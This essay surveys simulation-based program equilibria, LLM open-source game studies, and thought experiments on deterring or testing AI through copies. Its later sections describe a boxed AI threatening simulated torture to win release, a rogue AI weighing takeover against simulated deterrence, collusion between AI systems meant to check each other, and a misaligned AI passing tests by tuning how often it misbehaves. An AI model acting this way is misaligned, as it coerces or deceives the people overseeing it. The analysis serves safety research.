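These equilibria are very fragile. If one player's copy of CliqueBot contains an extra space, both programs defect. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a programmer from another community who writes a slightly different CliqueBot. The two versions would defect against each other, even though their programmers had the same idea.

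A program could instead look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies DupocBot, a program that defects unless it finds such a proof within a set length. Earlier work by Andrew Critch and others used Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to show that two copies of DupocBot find the proof and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each copy seems to need the other to cooperate first. This approach tolerates differences in how the programs are written. But a program can run an opponent without understanding it, whereas it may be impossible, as Cooper and colleagues point out, to prove anything useful about an opponent that is a large neural network.

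### Copying a simulated opponent

The simplest such program runs its opponent, giving it the program's own code as input, and returns whatever move the opponent returns. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But if both players submit it, each copy runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever returns a move.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) solves this with a small change. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its simulated opponent:

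```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:   return cooperate
    otherwise:            return opponent(FairBot)
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each run leads to 0.9 further runs on average, so a real run involves an average of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 nested calls. Eventually a run cooperates without simulating the other player. Every run above it copies that move, so both players get 3.

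If Row submits a program that always defects, Column's FairBot cooperates one time in ten and otherwise defects. Row's expected payoff is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

Row could try defecting only some of the time. Let *q* be the probability that Row's program defects against FairBot. Column's FairBot observes a separate run of Row's program, so it defects with probability 0.9*q*, independently of what Row's program does in real play. Row's expected payoff is 3 − 0.7*q* − 0.9*q*², which is below 3 whenever *q* is above 0. This calculation covers every program Row could submit, provided that the programs halt, so the two FairBots are in equilibrium.

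The same calculation for any ε gives an expected payoff of 3 − (1 − 3ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*². Constant defection is unprofitable as long as ε is at most 1/2, but occasional defection becomes profitable once ε exceeds 1/3. With ε = 0.4, a program that defects one time in ten gets about 3.01. Occasional defection becomes profitable at a lower ε partly because Column's simulation can miss a defection that happens in real play. An occasional defector also loses less when Column punishes it. It usually loses 3, because it usually cooperates in real play, whereas a constant defector loses 4.

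FairBot works because its simulation is indistinguishable from real play. In both, the opponent receives FairBot's own code as input. FairBot's cooperation also doesn't depend on how the opponent's code is written, so two versions by different programmers, with different small values of ε, still cooperate.

Oesterheld also considered programs that respond to the simulated move in ways other than copying it. These correspond to strategies in a repeated game where each player remembers only the opponent's last move. This short memory limits which equilibria the programs can support, even with two players.

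### Three or more players

With three players, FairBot would need to simulate two opponents, each of which would simulate two more. At ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 others on average, so the simulations multiply. The probability *f* that a run ever finishes satisfies *f* = 0.1 + 0.9*f*². The relevant solution is 1/9, so the program has an 8/9 chance of never returning a move.

One solution is to simulate a single opponent chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a simple three-player Prisoner's Dilemma if ε is at most 1/3. Defecting in this game punishes all the other players, so a player who sees a defection doesn't need to know who defected first.

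In another of their games, it matters who defects first. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from either player 2 or player 3 and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6.

Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. It loses 3 if player 3 responds by defecting, and another 3 if player 1 fines it, so deterring the defection takes both punishments. Suppose player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect. The simulated player 2 may have defected first, or it may have been punishing player 3 for a defection seen in a deeper simulation, so player 1 can't tell whether to fine player 2 or player 3. Cooper and colleagues show that Oesterheld's programs cannot support full cooperation in this game.

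### Simulating a whole history

To solve both problems, Cooper and colleagues let a program control the random numbers that its simulated opponents receive. Each program takes a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as an extra input and works as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is 0, it makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. These runs find counts of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *T* − 1.
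4. It treats the results as *T* rounds of a repeated game and chooses its move for the next round.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.52, 0.31, 0.87, 0.04. The count is 3. The program first runs every player's program on the sequence starting at 0.04, which produces opening moves. It then runs them on the sequence starting at 0.87 to get the second round, and on the one starting at 0.31 to get the third. It uses these three rounds to choose its move in the fourth.

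The nesting must end because each simulated program has a lower count than the program running it. A simulated program can't detect how many numbers have been removed from its sequence, so it can't determine whether its move is real. Because the program has a full history, player 1 in the game above can find out who defected first.

Done naively, the method repeats most of its simulations. With three programs and a count of 9, it requires 4⁹ − 1 = 262,143 simulated runs, of which only 27 are different. For small ε, the expected running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected time finite, and it then grows only polynomially in 1/ε as long as the programs' rules for choosing moves are fast.

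### Shared and private randomness

If all the programs receive the same random sequence, they find the same count and simulate the same history. Cooper and colleagues describe this, roughly, as recursive joint simulation without a central device. It leads to a similar folk theorem if ε is small enough. They also give each program some private random numbers. If a simulated program uses these, the simulation returns a marker instead of the program's move, and the other programs can punish it for randomising in private.

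Without a shared sequence, the folk theorem fails. Their example involves three pirates with 30 gold pieces.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If some defect and the rest cooperate, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
- If two hire lawyers, every pirate gets 9, whatever the third does.
- A single lawyer costs the pirate who hired it 1 piece if the others cooperate, and has no effect if anyone defects.

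Two pirates can hold the third to 9 by hiring lawyers, so the folk theorem for shared randomness allows an equilibrium in which all three cooperate and get 10. Now suppose each program has only its own random sequence. Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, and the number that decides this is so far along the sequence that the other programs never remove it. Within any one program's simulations, pirate 1 therefore defects in every round or in none. But pirates 2 and 3 use different sequences, so each has a separate 3/4 chance of seeing the defection, and neither learns whether pirate 1 will defect in real play.

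Suppose each hires a lawyer on seeing a defection. Both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 if its real program defects and 10 if it cooperates, or 13 on average. Its expected payoff is

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 it gets by cooperating. If the other two punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Shared randomness prevents this because pirates 2 and 3 would then see the defection together, and in the same cases in which pirate 1 really defects.

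Cooper and colleagues extend the negative result to all programs that use each other's code only by running it, subject to a mild condition on halting. Without shared randomness, none of these programs can make full cooperation an equilibrium for the pirates. CliqueBot is more fragile than programs that simulate each other, but it can support this equilibrium because it compares texts and so detects any change in another player's program with certainty.

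Private randomness is enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The game with fines has this form. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, it gains 5*q* on average, and each of the others sees the defection with probability at least (1 − ε)*q*. The two punishments then reduce its payoff by at least 6(1 − ε)*q* on average, so player 2 loses on average by defecting if ε is below 1/6.

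Running more than one simulation can also help. In one of their trust games, the truster can keep $3 or send it to the trustee, who receives $6 and can return $4 or nothing. If the truster simulates the trustee only once, the trustee does best to keep everything one time in four, as in the earlier trust game. If the truster runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both copies return $4, a trustee that keeps everything with probability *q* expects to earn (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is highest at *q* = 0, when it is always honest. This works because the honest program never simulates the truster, so the two simulations don't set off any others. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can support with private randomness.

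All these equilibria are robust to rewriting a program without changing its behaviour, because programs with the same outputs get the same treatment. In equilibria where a program always makes the same move, replacing it with any other program that makes that move against the others leaves all payoffs unchanged. As with recursive joint simulation, the players still have to agree on an equilibrium, and their programs have to be able to run each other. Cooperation can fail if a program stops too early or needs a different kind of input.

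### Tests that the opponent can recognise

Nested simulation is slow. The 2026 forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* explores whether a simpler test can identify "nice" programs, meaning those that don't exploit an opponent they expect to cooperate. In the first attempt, the tester runs the opponent against a simple program that always cooperates. If the opponent cooperates with that program, the tester cooperates in the real game.

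An exploiter can easily pass this test. It runs whatever opponent it faces without supplying a program as input. The simple cooperator ignores its input and cooperates, so the exploiter cooperates too. The real tester tries to run the missing program and crashes, and the exploiter can detect the crash and safely defect. The post's author concludes that an opponent can always recognise a test against a naive strategy, because it can see which program it is playing. FairBot avoids the problem by testing the opponent against FairBot itself.

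Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose each player can replace any program it might submit with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player likes in real play. Then the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. In their example, the opponent sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, so the program can do anything on the others. Testing can therefore deter bad behaviour only if a program can't distinguish real inputs from test inputs.

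The post's second attempt is a tester that reads the opponent's code instead of running it. The tester replaces each simulation of itself in that code with "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program could still defect. This correctly classifies FairBot as nice. But when two of these testers meet, neither contains a simulation to replace, so each fails to recognise the other and both defect.

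Correctly classifying a program as nice doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate. The post describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. The tester correctly classifies it as nice and cooperates, but the program may run out of time while simulating the tester and defect. It can do the same to FairBot. One reader suggested giving each program a computation budget, part of which it could pass on to the programs it simulates.

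### Who the player is

In a program game, the player is whoever submits the program. The definition of equilibrium compares the programs that a player could submit, so FairBot can simply execute its code, without preferences or beliefs about whether it is in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the players could be people who design AI agents, the agents themselves, or the parties to a smart contract (an agreement that a program carries out automatically). The programs could also be prompts that people write and language models interpret.

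If the program is itself an agent that chooses as it runs, we have to ask whether it would want to stick to its code. Consider Row's FairBot at the moment when it is supposed to cooperate outright. Suppose that it counts its copies as a thirder and reasons causally. At ε = 0.1, it gives probability 0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.53, to being either the real Row or a copy whose move will determine what the real Row does. Defecting would then gain 2, because the real Column cooperates independently. With the remaining probability of 0.47, its move determines what the real Column does, and defecting would cost it 3. The expected change is

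0.53 × 2 − 0.47 × 3 ≈ −0.37,

so it cooperates. For other values of ε, cooperation is again stable only if ε is at most 1/3, the same limit as before. In this case, the person submitting the program and an agent reasoning from inside it agree.

The agent and its submitter can disagree if the agent cares about something other than the submitter's payoff, or if it can tell a simulation from the real game. A person who submits a language model with instructions is also less certain of what they have committed to than someone who submits FairBot, because the model may interpret the instructions unexpectedly.

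### Language models in open-source games

Program games are also known as open-source games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88.0 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2 per cent of the time after they scrambled all the names in the code. Mistral Small, a weaker model, scored 40.2 per cent on the original code, but 79.7 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. Models made more mistakes on programs that randomise.

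In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0). The agents then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, for ten generations in all. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times and repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

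All three types did best against the cooperative agents but exploited them only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, as was one of only deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over.

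This is only weak evidence for program equilibrium, because the base game was itself repeated. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first generation and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move and doesn't need access to code. The experiment shows that models can write and interpret strategic programs, but not that visible code made them cooperate.

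Glass (2026) tested a game without a history of moves in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. He argues that if programs will ask an AI model to analyse their opponents, players may as well submit strategies in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either keeps them all or shares them equally with the recipient. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Glass assumes that extra units are worth less to someone who already has many, so sharing lowers the dictator's utility by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

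Glass ran nine strategies against each other and themselves, with each in both roles, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions. Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, won with a total of 59.1. A strategy that always shares came eighth with 48.1, and one that never shares came last with 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and not sharing are both consistent with its rule. FairBot needs its ε to resolve this, but here the model's output was to share. Glass attributes this result to the model that interprets the strategies, not to the strategies themselves, so two Mirrors could both refuse under a different model. The ranking also depends on his choice of nine strategies, seven of which are conditional, and on how little a player gives up by sharing. If every player submits the strategy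 that never shares, no one gains by switching, just as with mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Glass contrasts this with a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The programs were so bad at analysing it that the top three ignored their opponent's code and played randomly. Language models are much better at this. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code.

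Duclaux and colleagues used language models to write computer-checked proofs of how eight fixed programs behave against each other. The programs, rather than the language models, were the players, and they included DupocBot and others that always cooperate or always defect. The researchers found equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with none, and one in which both programs cooperate with probability 11/18. They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread. When the programs could see each other's full code, every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. Full cooperation is a bad outcome under that interpretation, so the designer would want to limit what the programs can learn about each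 other.

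## Threats and rewards aimed at possible copies

In the games so far, a copy's move matters because another player sees it and responds in real play. Whoever runs the simulation could also reward or punish the copy for what it does. An original that can't rule out being the copy may then behave in reality as the simulator wants. The best-known version is a thought experiment about a villain. Several writers on AI have proposed using the same method to restrain a machine that nobody can otherwise control.

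### Dr Evil's duplicate

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, puts Dr Evil in an impregnable base on the moon, from which he is about to destroy the Earth. A letter arrives from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. The Force has made a duplicate of Dr Evil and put him in a replica of the base, where his experiences match Evil's at every moment. The duplicate is reading the same letter. If he surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. Elga argues that Evil should surrender:

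1. Evil is sure that he and the duplicate are in the same subjective state, the one he is in now.
2. His memories of growing up as Dr Evil can't tell him which of the two he is, because the duplicate has them too.
3. He should therefore give equal credence to being Evil and to being the duplicate.
4. If he is the duplicate, refusing means torture, and his plans aren't worth that risk.

The third step relies on Elga's indifference principle: two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike. The principle applies to Evil because he is sure that the duplicate exists in his own world. It doesn't require anyone to take seriously the bare possibility of being a brain in a vat, since the vat belongs to a different possible world.

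Elga defends the principle with the case of Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. He adds a coin toss that has a 10 per cent chance of heads and no effect on the duplication, and makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

- His credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
- It should also be 10 per cent on the supposition that he is Al, because the toss is irrelevant to who he is.
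- It should still be 10 per cent on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second claim implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and the third implies that "tails and duplicate" is too. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45 per cent each. "Heads and Al" gets 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 50 per cent.

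Most of the dispute is about the third claim. Elga supports it with a variant in which only one of the two wakes, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows exactly what the third claim supposes. Al gave heads a 10 per cent chance before he slept, and Elga holds that waking gives him no evidence about the coin, since he already knew that somebody would wake with these memories. If Al could trust his memory of being Al, whoever woke should be confident that the coin had landed heads, the unlikely result.

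### Weatherson's objections

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts that Al's case is general enough to establish the principle, but rejects the coma argument. When Al wakes in that variant, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no definite probability for being Al, his probability for heads may become indefinite too. Weatherson says that having no reason to raise or lower a credence is not a reason to keep it, and he compares Al's situation to a bet on a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, gives each number a probability of 1/6. She then hears Mack celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and she has no precise probability for horse 2 winning.

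The algebra gives him some support. If Al's credence in being himself is *x* whichever way the coin lands, his credence in heads under the third claim's supposition is 0.1*x*/(0.1*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*)). This equals 10 per cent only when *x* is 1/2. So someone who doubts the even split has no independent reason to accept the third claim unless they find the coma case persuasive.

More broadly, Weatherson objects that the principle treats uncertainty as risk. A roulette player has good grounds for giving each of 37 slots the same probability, but Evil has no such grounds. Weatherson would describe Evil's state of mind with a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8 for each hypothesis. Using the same range for both hypotheses treats them alike without assigning 1/2 to either.

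Such a range doesn't necessarily help Evil. If torture is bad enough that he should surrender when his chance of being the duplicate is 0.2, he should also surrender at every higher value. He can reasonably refuse only if the range extends close to zero, which Weatherson allows. If the range runs from 0 to 1, making more duplicates also gives him no further reason to surrender, because the range is the same for a million duplicates as for one.

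Weatherson also shows that indifference leads to problems when there are infinitely many duplicates. If they have serial numbers and a duplicate must give every number equal credence, each number gets probability zero, although she certainly has one of them. In a variant where each person has two unknown numbers, learning the first, whatever it was, would make her certain that the second is larger, and learning the second would make her certain that the first is larger. Weatherson calls the argument persuasive but not decisive, since some probability theorists, notably Bruno de Finetti, accept such consequences. A similar problem arises in another of his cases, where there could be infinitely many duplicates but the probability of this is zero. Neither problem arises if a simulator can run only a limited number of copies.

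He thinks Elga can answer two other objections. The first is that in a long row of rooms whose colours change gradually from green to red, each room may look the same as the next, so equal credence would extend from one end to the other. Elga could reply by counting two rooms as alike only if they are indistinguishable from all the same rooms. The second is that some philosophers hold that the real Evil's evidence includes the fact that he is on the moon, so he isn't in his duplicate's position. That view is harder to apply to two runs of one program on the same input, since the program can't act on any difference between them.

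### Deterring an AI that does not exist yet

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a similar threat against a hostile AI, in a message to the mailing list SL4. He imagined two possible futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI that wants only to complete a certain calculation, and it will convert the whole Earth into computer hardware to do so. Nobody can stop the rogue once it exists, but people can make a public promise beforehand about what they will do in the good future:

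1. Around 2050, they will have the friendly AI build a copy of the rogue that might have existed, and give it the observations the rogue would have had.
2. They will run the copy until it has to decide whether to destroy humanity.
3. If it goes ahead, they will switch it off before it completes the calculation. If it holds back, they will let it finish.

A real rogue AI would have read about the promise and would not be able to tell whether it was the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050. In a 2007 blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson noted that this resembled Elga's argument and guessed that Elga would not really surrender in Evil's place. Nelson conceded that no human would change their behaviour because of this reasoning, and asked whether an AI might.

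Another post on Nelson's blog gives the rogue a payoff of 1 if it takes over completely, 0.999 if it takes over but leaves people reasonable autonomy, and 0 if its simulators switch it off. Leaving people autonomy guarantees 0.999. If *s* is the rogue's credence that it is the copy, a complete takeover has an expected payoff of 1 − *s*, so the rogue leaves people autonomy whenever *s* exceeds 0.001.

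The rogue is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could have produced its observations and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The program describing the copy's situation may be slightly longer than the one describing the original's. Since 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.001, the threat works as long as the copy's program is no more than about ten bits longer. The agent also assigns zero reward to any future it can't compute, so it would disregard simulators more powerful than itself. Nelson points out that this is specific to the agent's design and wouldn't hold for every AI.

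People in 2007 could hardly know which threat or offer would influence a superhuman AI. Nelson therefore suggested that they promise to ask the friendly AI afterwards which promise would have worked best, and then to act as if they had made that one.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "anthropic capture" for the more general case of an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. An AI could reason this way even if no one had promised it a reward, by guessing who would simulate it and what they would want. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* develops Nelson's version into a text addressed to the AI, which argues that the AI is probably inside a test of its benevolence with an unknown number of levels.

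*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), rejects the whole approach. It argues that a smart AI would know with great confidence when it had left a synthetic environment. Such an AI might worry a little about being in a larger simulation run by more advanced beings, but human efforts to simulate it first would have little to do with that worry. This seems a good objection to a simulation that today's engineers might build to fool a more capable AI. It seems weaker against Nelson's proposal, in which a friendly superintelligence builds the simulation.

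### When the AI makes the threat

Stuart Armstrong reversed the roles in a 2010 thought experiment. An AI confined to a sealed computer tells its keeper, Dave, that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It then adds that every copy will be in exactly his present situation and that it will torture only those who refuse to release it, and asks how certain he is that he is outside the box. On Elga's principle, the chance that he is the real Dave is less than one in a million.

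Dave is in a better position than Dr Evil because he has only the AI's word that the copies exist, whereas Dr Evil knows that the Force tells the truth and that his duplicate exists. An AI that has communicated with Dave through a text terminal probably lacks the information to make one faithful copy of him, and it may not have the computing power for millions. If it could copy him faithfully, it could also use the copy to find out whether he would give in. An AI that foresees that Dave will switch it off has no reason to threaten him. But this defence fails against an AI that has already committed itself to threatening everyone regardless of how they respond.

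### How many copies it takes

Suppose that one original and *n* copies exist in the same world, and that the target gives equal credence to being each of them. Let *G* be what the original gains by defying the demand, and *L* what a copy loses by defying it, counting both the punishment and the forgone reward. Defiance then changes the target's expected payoff by

(*G* − *nL*)/(*n* + 1),

so it gives in if *n* is greater than *G*/*L*. One duplicate is enough if Dr Evil would rather abandon his plan than be tortured. If he values the plan a hundred times as much as avoiding torture, the Force needs more than a hundred duplicates.

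The target may also doubt that the copies exist. A thirder who assigns probability *q* to their existence gives in when *qnL* is greater than *G*. With *q* at 1 per cent, the Force would need more than 10,000 duplicates to persuade the Evil who values his plan so highly. Threatening more copies could apparently make up for low credibility, but only if the target counts copies as a thirder does. A larger number of victims doesn't make a halfer more confident that a threat is genuine. At these stakes, a halfer who cares only about his own fate and considers only his present choice would never surrender. A thirder may also find larger threats less believable, and if *q* falls as fast as *n* rises, the extra copies don't strengthen the threat.

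Elga's principle doesn't apply to Nelson's rogue, since the original and its copies belong to different possible worlds. The rogue has to start with the probability of each future. Suppose it considers them equally likely and expects a hundred copies in the friendly one. A thirder's credence in being a copy is then 100/101 and a halfer's is 1/2, both far above the 0.001 that Nelson's example requires. If the rogue stood to gain ten times as much from a takeover as a copy could lose, the thirder would hold back, but a halfer concerned only with its own fate would attack.

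Nelson's numbers work only if a rogue AI gives up very little by sparing people. His open promise would use at most about a hundred-thousandth of the friendly future's resources. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount, and thought the two futures equally likely, would give up at most that fraction of its own resources in return. Sparing the Earth might take less than that. But Nelson's later list of problems, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), includes the possibility that even a tiny concession would involve a minimum loss or risk greater than anything people could offer.

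Rival simulators can cancel the incentive. If *m* other copies would each lose *K* by giving in, the target gives in only when *nL* exceeds *G* + *mK*. Elga said this problem left him "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and facing torture if it surrenders. The Force could respond with thousands of its own, and Evil with millions. Dave could similarly promise to reward a vast number of future copies of himself for refusing.

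A rogue AI would also have to consider simulators it knows nothing about, some of whom might punish restraint. If it had no idea which demands were more common, they would roughly cancel, and its choice would depend on *G*. Defenders of deterrence can reply that the possible simulators aren't equally plausible, since survivors have an obvious motive to reward mercy and few others have a motive to punish it. The rogue itself is one exception, because it might make copies and reward them for attacking. Nelson listed this as one way the plan could fail.

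### Whether the simulator would go through with it

Elga stipulates that the Force never misleads anyone, so we can assume it would carry out its threat. Without that stipulation, it would be unclear whether the Force would do so, because after ten minutes the real Evil would already have surrendered or refused. Torturing the duplicate couldn't change his decision. It would be cruel and would achieve nothing except perhaps a reputation for carrying out such threats. The truster in the trust game doesn't have this problem, because it runs the simulation in order to use the result.

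Nelson's simulators have even less to gain. By 2050, the people who made the promise are safe, and nothing they do to a copy will affect what a rogue did or would have done in 2040. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* calls this a "credibility gap": people may no longer want to follow through, or may keep a vague promise in the most convenient and least effective way. The simulation could also be expensive, the copy might escape, and later ethical rules might forbid creating an intelligence for this purpose. Nelson also mentions that a friendly AI with an unusual decision theory might run the simulations even if people no longer wanted them, which would make the promise unnecessary.

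A rogue that tried to use copies against its simulators would face the same difficulty. In a 2007 draft that he later marked as deprecated, Nelson considered an AI that creates simulated copies of itself to receive a future reward, so that it can expect to be one of them. Partway through, it would realise that it was the original and lose interest in going through with the plan. Since it could foresee this, it wouldn't start unless it could make itself unable to interfere with the copies.

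The target can try to commit first. Before it learns of any simulation threats, a rogue might modify itself to ignore them, and every faithful copy would then ignore them too. If the simulators respond by giving up, the modification has worked. If they punish defiant copies regardless, the rogue has only lost its reward in every simulation. It isn't obvious which side committed first, because the rogue exists later than the promise but may modify itself before reading it. Nelson's list includes a target that has a policy of ignoring "coercion" or retaliating against it. Such an AI might still accept an offer, and Nelson's plan is partly an offer, since a copy that holds back gets to finish its calculation. But the AI's policy might lead it to ignore the threat to switch it off.

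### Agents that care only about real outcomes

Dr Evil surrenders because the pain would be his own if he were the duplicate. Suppose instead that he cares only about destroying the Earth. His choice affects the Earth only if he is the original, in which case refusing destroys it and surrendering doesn't. He therefore refuses as long as he has any credence in being the original. In the formula, *L* is zero, so no number of duplicates is enough to make him surrender.

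The trust game and recursive joint simulation do work on agents of this kind, because in both, the copy's move changes what another player does in reality. Punishing the copy would add nothing to either.

The Force could persuade this single-minded Evil to surrender only by giving the duplicate's choice a real consequence. Suppose it had captured a second bomb, which he had aimed at Mars, and would launch it if the duplicate surrendered. If he wanted to destroy Mars even more than he wanted to destroy the Earth, and thought he was equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, he would surrender. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates the chooser, and the duplicate's treatment doesn't affect the decision.

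Nelson's rogue can't receive a benefit of this kind through its original, because no original exists in the future where the simulation is run. The reward therefore has to be something in that future that the rogue values. A calculation may qualify, since real hardware performs it and the answer is the same inside or outside a simulation. An AI that wants real paperclips would not value simulated ones, so the simulators would have to promise to manufacture real ones.

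## Testing an agent that cannot tell a test from deployment

A developer can test copies of an AI system and use their behavior to decide whether to release the system into the real world. As in the trust game, the developer doesn't have to threaten or reward the copies. The developer worries that the AI may be misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with those of the people deploying it, and may behave well in tests just so that it gets released. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what testing can achieve against such an AI when it can't tell a test from the real task.

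### The evaluation game

The AI is either aligned or misaligned, and the developer knows only how likely each is. The developer runs *N* tests that replicate the real task, looks at the results, and either deploys the AI or doesn't. In every run the AI behaves well or badly. Nobody gains or loses anything in a test, and everyone gets 0 if the developer doesn't deploy. If it does, the payoffs depend on what the AI then does:

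| | AI behaves well | AI behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | *G* | −1 |
| **Aligned AI** | *G* | −1 |
| **Misaligned AI** | −1 | *R* |

Both *G* and *R* are positive. The misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than do the job properly. Chen and colleagues chose this preference as a worst case.

The developer can't inspect the AI's aims, restrict what it does once deployed, or punish it. But the developer can start every run from the same saved state, so the AI remembers no earlier run, and can make the tests look exactly like the real task. The AI is then absentminded, and its plan is to misbehave with some probability *q*, independently in each run. Chen and colleagues assume it follows the plan that is best for it ex ante.

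A misaligned AI is worth deploying if it behaves well with probability above 1/(*G* + 1). The AI gains from deployment only if that probability is below *R*/(*R* + 1). When *R* is at most 1/*G*, no probability satisfies both conditions, and the developer can do no better than keep misaligned AIs out. When *R* is larger, some probabilities satisfy both, so the developer and the AI can both gain from deployment.

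### Screening and disciplining

Suppose the developer deploys the AI only if it behaves well in every test. An aligned AI always behaves well and always passes. A misaligned AI that always misbehaves never gets deployed, and one that never misbehaves gets deployed and loses 1. It does better by taking a chance. Its expected payoff is

(1 − *q*)ᴺ × [*qR* − (1 − *q*)],

which is highest when it behaves well with probability 1 − *q* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

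This has two effects. The AI sometimes misbehaves in a test, so the developer catches it (screening). It also sometimes behaves well after deployment, because it can't limit its good behaviour to tests (disciplining). The next table gives the figures for *R* = 4 and a 50% prior probability that the AI is misaligned.

| Tests | Misaligned AI behaves well in each run | It passes every test | Chance of misalignment after a clean record |
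|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 29% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 12% |
| 10 | 73% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding tests makes the AI more careful, because any given run is less likely to be deployment, but it also gives the AI more chances to misbehave. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first. In this example, the AI will never behave well more than 80 per cent of the time, because deployment would then have negative value to it. A long enough series of tests will therefore almost certainly expose it.

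If misconduct harms the developer ten times as much as good conduct benefits it (*G* = 0.1), a misaligned AI would have to behave well 91 per cent of the time to be worth deploying. It won't behave well that often, so the developer should screen for misaligned AIs. With ten tests, the developer's expected payoff is about 0.046, compared with 0.05 if it knew whether the AI was misaligned.

If the benefit of good conduct equals the harm from misconduct (*G* = 1), the developer breaks even on an AI that behaves well half the time. It can then do better than by screening out every misaligned AI. It runs a large number of tests and deploys the AI if the share of good results reaches a threshold slightly below 80 per cent. A misaligned AI responds by behaving well just often enough to pass, so the developer deploys both kinds. It earns 1 from an aligned AI and nearly 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from a misaligned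 one, for an average of nearly 0.8, compared with 0.5 from perfect screening. This case seems less relevant to the harms that people worry about most, where one act of misconduct would far outweigh the benefit of many good runs.

### What the developer has to commit to

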